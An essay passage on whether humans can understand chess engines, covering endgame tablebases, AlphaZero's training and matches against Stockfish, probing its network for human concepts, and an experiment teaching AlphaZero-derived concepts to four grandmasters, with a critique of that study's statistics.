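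Van Emden and Vellino argue that such programs also make the most economical use of memory and processing power. Storing a complete table takes a lot of memory and searching exhaustively takes a lot of time, while using rules and goals takes moderate amounts of both. But they concede that even the cheapest computer can now hold the queen and rook table, so saving memory and processing power is no longer a reason to stay inside the window.

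Michie drew his warning about machines that people cannot understand from a steel mill. In the 1970s the Dutch company Hoogovens used a computer to control rollers that had to run at precisely matched speeds. The results were disappointing, so the company kept human operators to supervise the computer and override it if necessary. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, and they tended to intervene when it was performing better than they could. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

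Michie concluded that people cannot supervise a system whose programmers considered only its performance, and he gave air-traffic control and nuclear power as other examples. One story about a steel mill, retold several times, is weak evidence for such a general claim. But the story describes a centaur's problem well, because a human who cannot follow the engine may overrule it too often at first and too seldom later. Van Emden and Vellino apply the idea to a grandmaster who consults a computer during a game. They expect that if he already has a reasonably good move in mind, seeing a better one will not change his mind, but reasons for the better move might.

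### Could correct play have no short description?

Tablebases allow a more precise version of the argument that engine moves are beyond human comprehension. In this version, correct play in some endings follows no pattern a person could learn, so any rule has nearly as many exceptions as cases.

A counting argument shows that, in principle, an endgame table may have no short set of rules that reproduces it. The table for two bishops against a knight has about 121 million entries. If each entry could independently be "win" or "no win", there would be 2^121,000,000 possible tables. A 200-page rulebook with 3,000 characters a page contains about 4.8 million bits, so there are only about 2^4,800,000 such rulebooks. Nearly all of the possible tables would therefore have no rulebook of that length.

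But chess tables are not arbitrary, because the rules of chess and the six steps for working backwards determine every entry. Those rules and steps fit on a few pages, so every tablebase technically has a short description. A person cannot use it, though, because working out a single entry may require the whole computation. The argument therefore holds only if some endings have no human window, in Michie's terms, meaning no description that is both short enough to learn and quick enough to apply at the board.

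The seven-piece Syzygy tables take up about a third of a bit per position, so they must contain a great deal of regularity. This does not show that a person could understand the reasons for the moves. The compressed files still total 18.4 terabytes, far more than anyone could learn, and a compression program can exploit patterns that mean nothing to a chess player.

The argument also sets the standard too high. A table gives the quickest win, but a player needs only a move that keeps the win and makes some progress. Browne won on his second attempt with moves that were far from optimal. An ending might have good rules for winning within fifty moves even if it has no usable rules for finding the fastest mate.

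### The rules that players have found

The English grandmaster John Nunn did the most to turn tables into advice. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, he used Thompson's tables to analyse more than twenty endings, and he ended the last by predicting that people would keep finding more human-friendly explanations. One of his ideas is the "third-rank defence" in queen against rook, in which the rook keeps the enemy king away by standing on the third rank from the edge where its own king is. Rubery shows an example that takes 19 moves to win even with perfect play. Players who know the defence can aim for it when defending and plan how to break it down when attacking.

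Players may also know more than they can put into rules, so they may have learned to play an ending even if nobody has written down the rules for it. Michie (1982) describes patterns in rook against knight that masters recognise easily but that are "effectively impossible to program". Ross Quinlan's program ID3 could learn to classify these patterns from examples by building a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the position.

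Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that programs could go further and invent the concepts themselves. They tested a program named CIGOL on the simple problem of identifying illegal positions with king and rook against king. It received two examples in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, on c4 and d5 and then on c5 and d6. It first guessed that any position with the kings on those two files and the rook on h1 was illegal, but the user rejected this rule. It then proposed an unnamed relation that held between ranks 4 and 5 and between ranks 5 and 6. The user recognised the relation and named it "adjacent". The program had formed a concept that a person could use, but every beginner already has that concept. Inventing one that Roycroft lacked would be far harder.

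### What would show that an ending has no usable rules

One expert's failure to find usable rules for an ending cannot show that it has no human window, since the next expert may think of a better concept. A fair test would first set a standard of play, such as winning within fifty moves from any position where the tablebase shows this is possible. Researchers would then have strong players and learning programs look for the best rules that fit in ten pages, a hundred pages and so on, and test those rules on positions not used to write them. If each added page covered only a few more positions, and well-trained players did no better, that would be strong evidence that the ending has no human window.

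It would still not be proof, because the length of a set of rules depends on the concepts available for writing it. A player who knows the idea of zugzwang can describe how Browne won the rook in a few sentences, while a player who doesn't would need a long list of separate positions.

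## AlphaZero's games and the human concepts found in its network

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing itself, with no human games to copy. It started without zugzwang or any other concept players use to describe good moves. If humans can recognise the reasons for its moves, those reasons must come from chess itself.

### How AlphaZero trained

Self-play training tries to reduce the network's error, or loss, for which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give this formula:

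loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and v is the value the network predicted. For each legal move, π is the move's share of the search's visits and p is the probability the policy assigns to it. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives a position a value of +0.2 and gives moves A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The search spends 90 per cent of its visits on A, and the player to move goes on to lose. The first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the second is about 0.55. Training lowers the value of such positions. It also raises the probability of A towards 0.9, even though the player lost, because the result affects only the value term. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the policy a better target.

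Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions in each. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 steps, which took about four hours. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand thought the four hours "not too relevant", because he reckoned his laptop would need a couple of decades to do the same work.

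### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind held the first match in private, according to Chess.com's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with White, and lost none. Tord Romstad of the Stockfish team replied that the conditions had weakened Stockfish, because its programmers had put a lot of work into how it divides its time between moves, which is useless at a fixed minute per move. He also said that DeepMind had used an older version on an unusual, untested hardware set-up. ChessBase (2017), which reported his objections, added that Stockfish had played without an opening book or endgame tablebases, and that DeepMind had published only ten games, all AlphaZero wins.

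A longer match in 2018 addressed most of these complaints. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) is the source for the details, except the last two rows, which follow from the results and the Elo formula.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
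| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | no | yes |
| AlphaZero's average score | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Equivalent rating lead | 100 points | 52 points |

AlphaZero's lead was about half as large under the fairer conditions. That suggests Romstad's criticism had some merit, but DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero between the matches, so the two results can't show how much the conditions mattered. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish by a similar margin and won against a version with a strong opening book.

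The objection about hardware is harder to settle. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips, which VentureBeat compared to a workstation with several powerful graphics cards, while Stockfish used ordinary processors. DeepMind's matches with unequal thinking time partly address this objection. AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish won only when it had thirty times as much time as AlphaZero.

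In 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues call this selective search arguably more "human-like". But Hassabis told VentureBeat that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, while AlphaZero looks at 3.6 million in a minute. No player could therefore follow all of AlphaZero's search either.

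### What grandmasters said about the moves

A player who says "I would not have played it" did not find the move or did not trust it, but may well see the reason for it after studying it. "I cannot explain it" applies only if the player still sees no reason for the move after that study.

In game 5 of the ten games published in 2017, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 on move 21. ChessBase ran Houdini 6.02, another leading engine, on the position for an hour at 9 million positions a second, and it did not find the move. But ChessBase's reviewer could check the move by analysing its consequences, and he had no doubt that it was the decisive one.

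In most of the well-known reactions, grandmasters don't claim that the moves lack an explanation. Anand complained about how the program learned, finding it annoying that it could work out so much from the rules so quickly. Peter Heine Nielsen said he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess and now felt he knew. The American grandmaster Robert Hess, who analysed three of the 2018 games on video, called the games "immensely complicated". A player can say this and still know what each side is trying to do, since the difficulty may lie in checking all the lines.

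In a remark from June 2019 that opens Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said that its influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style". To change his style this way, a player must take something from the games that he can use in new positions. Carlsen was describing his own play, so this is weak evidence of how much he learned, but it hardly fits the idea that AlphaZero's moves were beyond explanation.

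### A sacrifice that paid off twenty moves later

Game 9 of the ten illustrates such an explanation. AlphaZero had White. The centre was locked, with White's pawns on d4 and e5 and Black's on d5 and e6, and Black's king was still in the middle, on d7.

AlphaZero played 30.Bxg6, taking a pawn with its bishop. If Black recaptures at once, White's queen takes the pawn on e6 with check, supported by the knight on g5. Stockfish therefore took the knight first, and the game went 30...Bxg5 31.Qxg5 fxg6. White had given up a bishop and a knight for a bishop and a pawn, or six points for four on the usual scale, with no checkmate or quick win of material in sight.

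The purpose of the sacrifice became clear with 32.f5. After 32...Rg8 33.Qh6 Qf7, AlphaZero pushed the pawn again, to f6, where the pawn on e5 protected it. The result, which ChessBase calls "a deadly bind", left Black with more pieces but little to do with them. Pawns on light squares shut in the extra piece, a light-squared bishop on b7, and the pawn on f6 kept Black's pieces off e7 and g7. White later exchanged queens, walked the king to e7 to help the f-pawn, and won about twenty moves after 34.f6.

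This explanation also applies to other positions, where a sacrifice can be worth the material if it leaves the opponent with pieces that cannot get back into play. It also suggests that if Black's bishop had stood outside its own pawn chain, White would probably not have had enough compensation for the piece.

AlphaZero's value network could rate the bind highly without calculating a winning line, because similar positions had gone well in self-play. But this explains the sacrifice only by describing how such networks work in general. It doesn't draw on the network's activations or show how AlphaZero chose this particular move.

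### What Sadler and Regan took from the games

The most thorough attempt to explain AlphaZero's play is the 2019 book *Game Changer*, by the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the Woman International Master Natasha Regan. Sadler, a two-time British champion according to chess24, had already chosen 20 games from the 2018 match for DeepMind to publish.

They sorted the games by theme. AlphaZero put its pieces on squares where they were hard to dislodge and restricted the opponent's pieces. It advanced a rook's pawn towards the enemy king, often until the pawn was deep in Black's position and took away the king's escape squares. It played to control the squares of one colour, and it sacrificed material to gain time or space or to damage the king's defences.

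Players knew all of these ideas before 2017, although AlphaZero gave up more for them than players had and waited longer for a return. Sadler and Regan could therefore describe its style in words that club players already know, which contradicts the claim that its moves generally have no short explanation.

Explaining games that AlphaZero won is easier than explaining why it chose its moves. A rook's pawn also advances in many games where the attack fails, so a theme picked out from wins gives little idea of when to use it. A harder test would be to show readers new positions with several reasonable moves and check whether the themes help them predict AlphaZero's choice.

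There is better evidence that some of the patterns are not unique to one program. Chess.com reported in 2018 that AlphaZero and Leela both tended to place a lone advanced pawn where it cramped the opponent, and seemed to have learned this independently. If two separately trained networks arrive at the same plan, it probably works because of something in chess itself.

### Whether elite players took up the ideas

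González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), treated AlphaZero's arrival as a natural experiment. Chess players had not caused it, so a later change in their play could be a result of it. They report the first causal evidence that an AI trained without human examples affected how people produce ideas. However, such a change is difficult to attribute to AlphaZero alone, because Leela gave anyone access to the same kind of engine from 2018.

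Bilalic and Vaci, in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, examined 2.8 million decisions by elite players over four decades. The standard of play improved markedly in the late 1990s, when personal computers and the internet spread, and again when neural-network engines arrived. This supports the idea that players learned from the new engines, but it does not show that they understood more, because a grandmaster can memorise a strong move without knowing why it is strong.

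Game results are even harder to interpret. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied the period after autumn 2020, when much stronger neural-network engines became freely available. By the end of 2021, the share of draws in classical chess had risen by about four percentage points, while the distribution of ratings had hardly changed. Ratings are relative, so they need not rise when everyone improves. The extra draws could reflect an overall improvement, or players memorising more of the same safe openings.

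### Memorised moves in 2025 and 2026

According to TechSpot, top players now often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine. The German grandmaster and trainer Jan Gustafsson calls relying on these lines uncritically "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's first choice. This works until the opponent leaves the prepared line, when the player can lose without understanding why.

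Some memorised moves have reasons that are very hard to find during a game. Crónica's *La IA en el Ajedrez (1)* (2026) gives a line that starts 1.d4 d5 2.c4 dxc4 3.e4 c5 4.d5 Nf6 5.Nc3 b5. Black wants to push the b-pawn again to attack the knight. White's best reply is the quiet 6.Bf4, which Crónica considers almost impossible to find without preparation, and Black's best answer is 6...g5, which offers a pawn.

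Black's absurd-looking pawn offer, 6...g5, is meant to lure White's bishop away from f4 before Black plays ...b4. If Black plays 6...b4 immediately, White's knight goes to b5 and threatens to jump to c7, where it would attack Black's king and rook with the bishop's support. A player can learn this reason in a minute and, unlike someone who has memorised only the moves, will then know what to do if White declines the pawn.

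Players also choose moves that engines rate lower. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu chose a reply in the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, that engines had long rated as inferior. Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title, said on commentary that he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to work out his own replies and lost. Engines evaluate moves as if both sides will reply perfectly, so Praggnanandhaa was using knowledge of his opponent that no engine evaluation contained.

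Players prepared surprises like this before engines existed. In *Beware the Centaur's Hooves*, the English grandmaster Speelman (2026) compares Fabiano Caruana's preparation for a recent event with the gambit Frank Marshall sprang on José Raúl Capablanca in 1918. Engines have mainly made such surprises more common. In NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026), Anand asks how a player can make sense of 20 or 30 new conclusions a day, and argues that deep understanding is now the only thing separating top players. He also says the brain connects more patterns than people can explain. A grandmaster who cannot explain a move may therefore know more about it than a player who has only memorised it.

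### Reading human concepts from the network

All of these explanations came from studying the moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), by a team at DeepMind and Google, examined the network itself, testing whether concepts that humans use could be read from its activations. The team included Hassabis, who had described parts of AlphaZero as a black box, and the former world champion Kramnik. PNAS published a revised version of the paper in 2022.

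AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations. For each layer the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to calculate a concept from those activations:

predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The z's are the activations, and the w's and b are numbers chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the king is in check, the formula turns the sum into a probability. Together, the w's form a concept vector, the direction in the activations along which the concept increases.

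To get correct answers for training the probes, the researchers calculated the value of each concept in positions from 100,000 human games. Some concepts were terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including pins, forks and features of the pawn structure. For each numerical concept, they fitted the probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

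With 16,384 activations to combine, a probe might pick up accidental patterns, so the researchers added a penalty for large weights w, which pushes most of them to zero. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw board position and to an untrained network, and trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. If a probe did much better on the trained network than in these comparisons, the network's training must have made the concept easier to read.

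They scored numerical concepts with r², which compares the probe's errors with those of always guessing the average:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose four positions have true scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared distances of the true scores from their average of 1.5 add up to 5, so r² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. r² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

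| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 from layer 10, once training passed 64,000 steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | more accurate with each stretch of layers, up to the end |
| Stockfish 8's material score | harder to read from later layers after 100,000 steps |
| Stockfish 8's imbalance score (which mix of pieces each side has) | readable in early layers but not in the last |
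| Pawns on the same colour as a bishop | hard to read from any layer |

Many concepts could barely be read from the network until about 32,000 of the million training steps, after which accuracy improved quickly. In the finished network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers or so and then levelled off. The mate threat was an exception. Recognising it requires looking a move ahead, so the result was an early hint of look-ahead inside the network.

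In the 12 cases where a probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish follows such exchanges in its search, so its evaluation can ignore them. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so it helps if its network takes the capture into account.

### What the network learned first

McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value for a position from human concepts alone. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled close to the usual piece values after about 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's broader terms, material mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

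Kramnik drew similar conclusions from games between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training, before he saw the other results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, and Kramnik thought the weaker version misjudged material in complicated positions. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. By 128,000 steps, the program was better at recognizing which attacks would work, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material. Because his assessment agreed with the probe results, it is less likely that either simply reflected what the researchers expected.

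AlphaZero's preferences differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, many players consider 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave 3...Nf6 a probability of around 90 per cent, while the other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred 3...a6. A grandmaster might find no chess reason for one network's strong preference, because it depended on how training happened to go. These probabilities were calculated before any search, and search could still change the final move.

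### What a probe cannot show

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Since most of the readings levelled off halfway through the network, McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts mainly covered the earlier layers. The later layers might be used to choose moves or to calculate something the researchers had not probed for. They also searched the activations for patterns without starting from human concepts, but most of the patterns they found in later layers remained unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* points out that studying AlphaZero's games by hand has the same weakness, because people look for what they already know.

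A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than the concept it is meant to find. Suppose kings are usually less safe when both queens are on the board. A probe for king safety could then do fairly well by detecting queens, and testing it on new positions would not reveal the mistake if the same correlation held there.

The network can represent a concept without using it to choose a move. A linear probe could recover Stockfish's imbalance score from the early layers but not from the last, and the score had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. The network may have used the score for an intermediate calculation or not at all, and probing cannot show which.

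To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers would have to change the concept and see whether the network's output changed. Changing it on the board usually changes other things as well. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its own king. Moving the queen to where the opponent can't capture it would put the king in check. Researchers could instead alter the network's activations directly, but this might push the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output could become meaningless.

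## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Probes do not show whether AlphaZero's network contains ideas nobody has defined, or whether a person could learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated both questions in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted concept vectors from the network without deciding beforehand what to look for, turned the most promising ones into chess puzzles, and gave the puzzles to Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. All four have won a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess. PNAS published a revised version in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

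### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues write M for what a machine knows and H for what humans know. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains ideas such as king safety, which McGrath's team had found in AlphaZero with probes. H − M contains what only humans know, which would include a player's knowledge that his opponent is uncomfortable in an old line of the Ruy Lopez. Schut and colleagues wanted to reach M − H, which contains what only the machine knows.

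Their example of M − H comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both him and the commentators. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's team estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. But a low probability shows only that people would not have predicted the move. It belongs in M − H only if the idea behind it was also new to them.

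An engine can also outplay people just by calculating more, without using any ideas they lack. Schut and colleagues don't count this as superhuman knowledge. They reserve the term for ideas that people lack and new ways of reasoning with ideas that people already have.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant to that task. Someone who has the concept of a beak can use it to find the beak on an unfamiliar bird. Likewise, a chess concept should help a player find good moves in new positions. Having a concept is close to being able to explain a move, since the idea has to work in other positions, but the player need not be able to put it into words.

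### From two lines of play to a concept vector

To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart, which gives the stronger version an expected score of about 0.61. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policies preferred different moves. The stronger version's different choices probably reflected something it learned late in training, though some of the disagreements may have been arbitrary, like the split between 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 in the Ruy Lopez.

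In each position, AlphaZero's MCTS produces a chosen line, made up of its own moves and the predicted replies, along with weaker lines that it rejected. If there was a reason for the choice, the chosen line should show more of some concept, such as active pieces, than a weaker line does, or it should avoid something, such as losing a piece. When the two lines had similar values and visit counts, the researchers dropped the pair, because the choice between them could have been random.

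Let z⁺ₜ stand for the network's activations t half-moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for its activations at the same point in the weaker line. The task is to find the vector v that makes

‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible, on condition that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line

Here v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most of the entries of v to zero, so the vector uses only the activations needed. If the chosen line avoids the concept, the inequality is reversed.

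A vector of all zeros would meet every condition as written, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap is 1 and the network has only three activations.

| | Chosen line | Weaker line |
|---|---|---|
| After one half-move | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |
| After two half-moves | 4, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 2 |

The vector (1, 0, 0) uses only the first activation. It scores the chosen line 3 against 2 and then 4 against 3, which meets both conditions, and its entries sum to 1. The vector (1, ½, ½) also produces a gap of 1 each time, but its entries sum to 2, so the method selects (1, 0, 0).

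The real vectors have up to 16,384 numbers, and many of them could separate one pair of lines by accident. Schut and colleagues therefore added weaker lines that branch off after AlphaZero has played part of its plan. Requiring the same vector to satisfy the inequalities for all of these lines makes it less likely to reflect an accidental pattern or mix several ideas.

### Where AlphaZero's games differ from human games

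To decide which layers to search, the researchers fed positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer they measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build all of them. If every position's activations were a mixture of the same two patterns, the rank would be 2.

| Layer | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
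|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main part, AlphaZero's games had 412 more independent patterns than the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5 per cent. AlphaZero's games also had more in layer 23, which belongs to the policy, but the difference was smaller. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in these two layers.

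The researchers argue that the extra patterns must arise inside the network, because the raw positions from AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank than those from human games. This answers the possible objection that AlphaZero's longer games might simply contain more varied positions.

By itself, though, the difference in rank is weak evidence for knowledge that humans lack. A gap of 412 means that at least 412 patterns from AlphaZero's games are not found in the human games, but those patterns need not correspond to ideas. Grandmasters also avoid many positions because they think they are bad, and such positions will be missing from their games even if the grandmasters understand them well.

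### Which concepts a network could learn

Many of the vectors represented concepts that players already know, or applied only to the position they came from. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to another network.

Schut and colleagues first collected prototypes of each concept, which are positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's line from a weaker one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. The researchers expect most players to continue the attack by taking on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any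 label oversimplifies it.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers selected the latest version that chose the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions. This version could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept. The researchers trained it to match the finished network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on others, so it could not pass by memorising the answers. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

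For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that studied a concept's prototypes learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. They therefore seem to have learned something general about AlphaZero's play as well as the particular concept.

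A concept that passes this test is useful to a network, but a person may still be unable to learn it. The student network was built like its teacher and had learned from the same kind of self-play, so it may have needed only a small adjustment, whereas a grandmaster has to work the concept out from the moves.

### Which concepts were new to humans

The next filter compared each remaining concept with the patterns found in human games and in AlphaZero's games. For each set of games, the researchers found the main directions in the activations and used them to reconstruct the concept vector as closely as possible. They then calculated a novelty score:

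novelty = error with the human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

For example, a concept vector might be (3, 4). If the human games supply only the direction (1, 0), the closest match is (3, 0), with an error of 4. If AlphaZero's games supply only (0, 1), the closest match is (0, 4), with an error of 3. The novelty score is the first error minus the second, 4 − 3 = 1, so AlphaZero's games describe the concept better.

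The researchers repeated the comparison with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games did better every time. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the student test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the student test and 17 or 18 passed both tests.

A concept can pass the novelty test even if human games describe it quite well, as long as AlphaZero's games describe it a little better. So the label "M − H" can overstate how new the surviving concepts are. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, such as long-term compensation for a sacrifice, but argue that it can still be new in the kinds of position where it applies.

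### How the grandmasters did

The researchers chose world-class players because they expected ideas at the edge of human knowledge to be within reach only for people already there. Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player, and worked through three phases:

1. The grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
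3. The grandmaster tried to solve four new puzzles for each concept.

Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to phase 1 or phase 3. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or what any of the concepts meant. They also asked the players to write down their thoughts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the reasoning behind it was wrong.

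All four players did better in phase 3. The percentages and the totals below are arithmetic from the published scores.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player solved 7 of 15 puzzles in phase 3, a gain of 6 percentage points, but that gain fits 7 of 16, or 44 per cent. With 16 puzzles, the phase 3 total for all four players would be 24 of 52, or 46 per cent. Either way, the players went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

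The players studied 13 concepts in all. Their scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A concept that one grandmaster seems to have learned

In one phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings out a bishop and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, it retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

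AlphaZero's line continues 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4, after which Black's bishop is attacking White's queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with 13.hxg4, and play continues 13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4. White has given up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points of material for six. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if that pawn were on h7. Presumably the pawn on h6 gives White a target when the pawn on g4 advances to g5.

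A player can check this line and learn from it that a small weakness provoked early can decide whether a later sacrifice works. Provoking weaknesses is an old idea, but doing it to prepare a queen sacrifice that brings no immediate gain seems to be new.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with the quiet 21.Qd2. The grandmaster missed this one too, but could explain the move after seeing AlphaZero's line. On d2, the queen stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects the pawn on f4 and will be better placed if White later plays b4. White's king is on b1, so this sacrifices a pawn that shelters the king. AlphaZero still plays 26.b4, and its queen, rook and bishop then join an attack on Black's queenside. The grandmaster called the idea "not natural".

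This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept combines tactics against the opponent's weaknesses with long-term improvements in piece placement. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also graphed the concept vector's relations to known concepts and found links with space and recapturing material. A player could hardly use such a broad description to decide between 9.Bg5 and 9.Be3.

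If the player did learn the concept, they learned it by studying examples, without being given a rule. This is plausible, since masters can also recognise patterns in rook against knight that Michie found almost impossible to program. But without a clear statement of the idea, it is difficult to tell whether the player learned the concept that the vector represents or something else that the puzzles had in common.

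### A concept that the grandmaster did not learn

Schut and colleagues also show two puzzles for a concept where teaching did not help. The solutions are 33.g4 and 18.a4. Both are pawn moves by White, but on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. A player would have to use the lines that follow to work out what connects them.

The failure may have occurred because the concept is too hard for people, the examples were poor, or the vector doesn't stand for a single idea. It could also have been bad luck. Suppose that studying a concept raises a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25 to 50 per cent. With only four puzzles in each phase, the player's score would still fail to rise about a third of the time. So even if the players had learned all 13 concepts that well, we would expect no improvement on four or five of the concepts, and the actual number was five.

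For the same reason, a higher score on one concept is poor evidence that a player learned it. The rise from zero to two on the concept with 9.Bg5 could easily have happened by chance.

### Chance, and the missing control group

The players probably improved, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error is an estimate of how far chance is likely to have shifted the average. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. For these results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 times its standard error, compared with about seven times using the published standard error.

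A rougher test leads to a similar conclusion. Because the puzzles were assigned at random, a player who had learned nothing would be as likely to do worse as to do better. If none of the four players had learned anything, the chance that all of them would improve is at most 1 in 16, and the chance that at least eight of the ten changes by concept would be improvements is about 5.5 per cent. Neither figure is low enough to rule out luck, and with so few puzzles, an easier set in phase 3 could account for part of the gain.

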